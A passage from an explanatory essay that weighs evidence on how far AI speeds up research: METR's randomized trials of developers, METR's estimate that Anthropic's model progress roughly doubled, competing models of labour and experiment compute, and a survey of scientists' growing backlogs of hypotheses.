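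These proofs needed no new observations of the world. Logic alone determines whether a mathematical statement follows from the axioms, and a computer can check a complete proof. As with an encrypted message, the evidence is already there and the hard part is the search. In the speed-up formula, f is therefore close to zero, and the total speed-up is close to s, the gain in thinking speed.

Mathematicians sometimes calculate examples to test an idea, and an AI may submit many faulty proofs to a checker before one passes. But these attempts take only computing time, and an AI can make millions of them. Even the greatest results in mathematics are therefore little help in estimating how many reactions a chemist's AI would need. Mathematical results can still save experiments indirectly. After the November proof, for example, nobody needs to test methods meant to achieve an exponent below 2.25.

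### Programmers with and without AI

Many researchers spend much of their time programming, so studies of programmers help estimate s. METR (2026) describes two trials in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
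| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, developers from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The second trial included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. An 18 per cent cut in time corresponds to a 1.2-fold speed-up, but both of the trial's confidence intervals include zero effect.

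METR believes the true gains were larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

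These trials measured only speed. METR didn't count how often the developers ran their programs, so a faster finish could come from fewer tests, faster typing or an agent that ran many tests while the developer did something else. The results also predate the models of late 2026.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

To estimate how quickly a whole company was progressing, METR staff later spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR found the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

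Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it is very unsure of this share. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

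Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's staff say in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

To double overall progress, AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than two, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

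1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Algorithms improve through researchers' work and through compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same compute, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.
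3. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up needed today may be about ten.

Cotra calls this figure very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. These reports are weak support, because METR found in trials that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

The second step assumes that compute for experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions this. If AI lets researchers produce ideas and code faster, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which

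software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute for experiments^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the resulting acceleration. Taking 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent puts AI's direct share at 44 per cent.

The disagreement matters for sample efficiency. Suppose that software progress has doubled. In Tadepalli's model, this could happen because labour became 3.5 times as productive while compute for experiments stayed the same. Each unit of compute would then produce twice as much progress, perhaps because researchers chose better experiments or ran smaller ones. Progress could also have doubled because labour and compute both doubled, in which case each unit of compute would produce no more progress than before.

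METR's published findings don't distinguish between these possibilities. Chan and Huamani report that METR confidently ruled out growth in *training* compute as the cause, but compute for experiments is separate, and Tadepalli infers its growth mostly from Anthropic's incentives. METR also found no shortage of compute or data holding back Anthropic's progress. This is evidence against an immediate limit, but it is also consistent with Anthropic continuing to buy more chips. METR's estimate is therefore good evidence of faster research, but it doesn't establish whether that research needs fewer experiments.

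### More hypotheses than scientists can test

Scientists outside AI companies often can't expand their experiments so easily. In a September 2026 survey, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how AI had changed their work. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

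The speed-up formula predicts this when AI raises s more than k. Experiments take up a growing share of the remaining time, even if each one takes no longer than before. Checking AI's output also uses up some of the time saved. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89 per cent spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46 per cent more than a quarter. Mihai Codreanu, a lead author on the survey, points out that a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system to confirm a prediction about what it does.

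Robots can relieve only part of this pressure. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that the experiments laboratories can automate are mostly some kinds of chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder.

The survey measures how scientists experience their work, not how many experiments they need for each discovery. A backlog can grow even if sample efficiency improves. Suppose a laboratory has ten new ideas a month and can test eight, so its backlog grows by two a month. If an AI doubles the number of ideas to 20 and halves the number of experiments needed to test each one, the laboratory can test 16 ideas a month, but its backlog grows by four.
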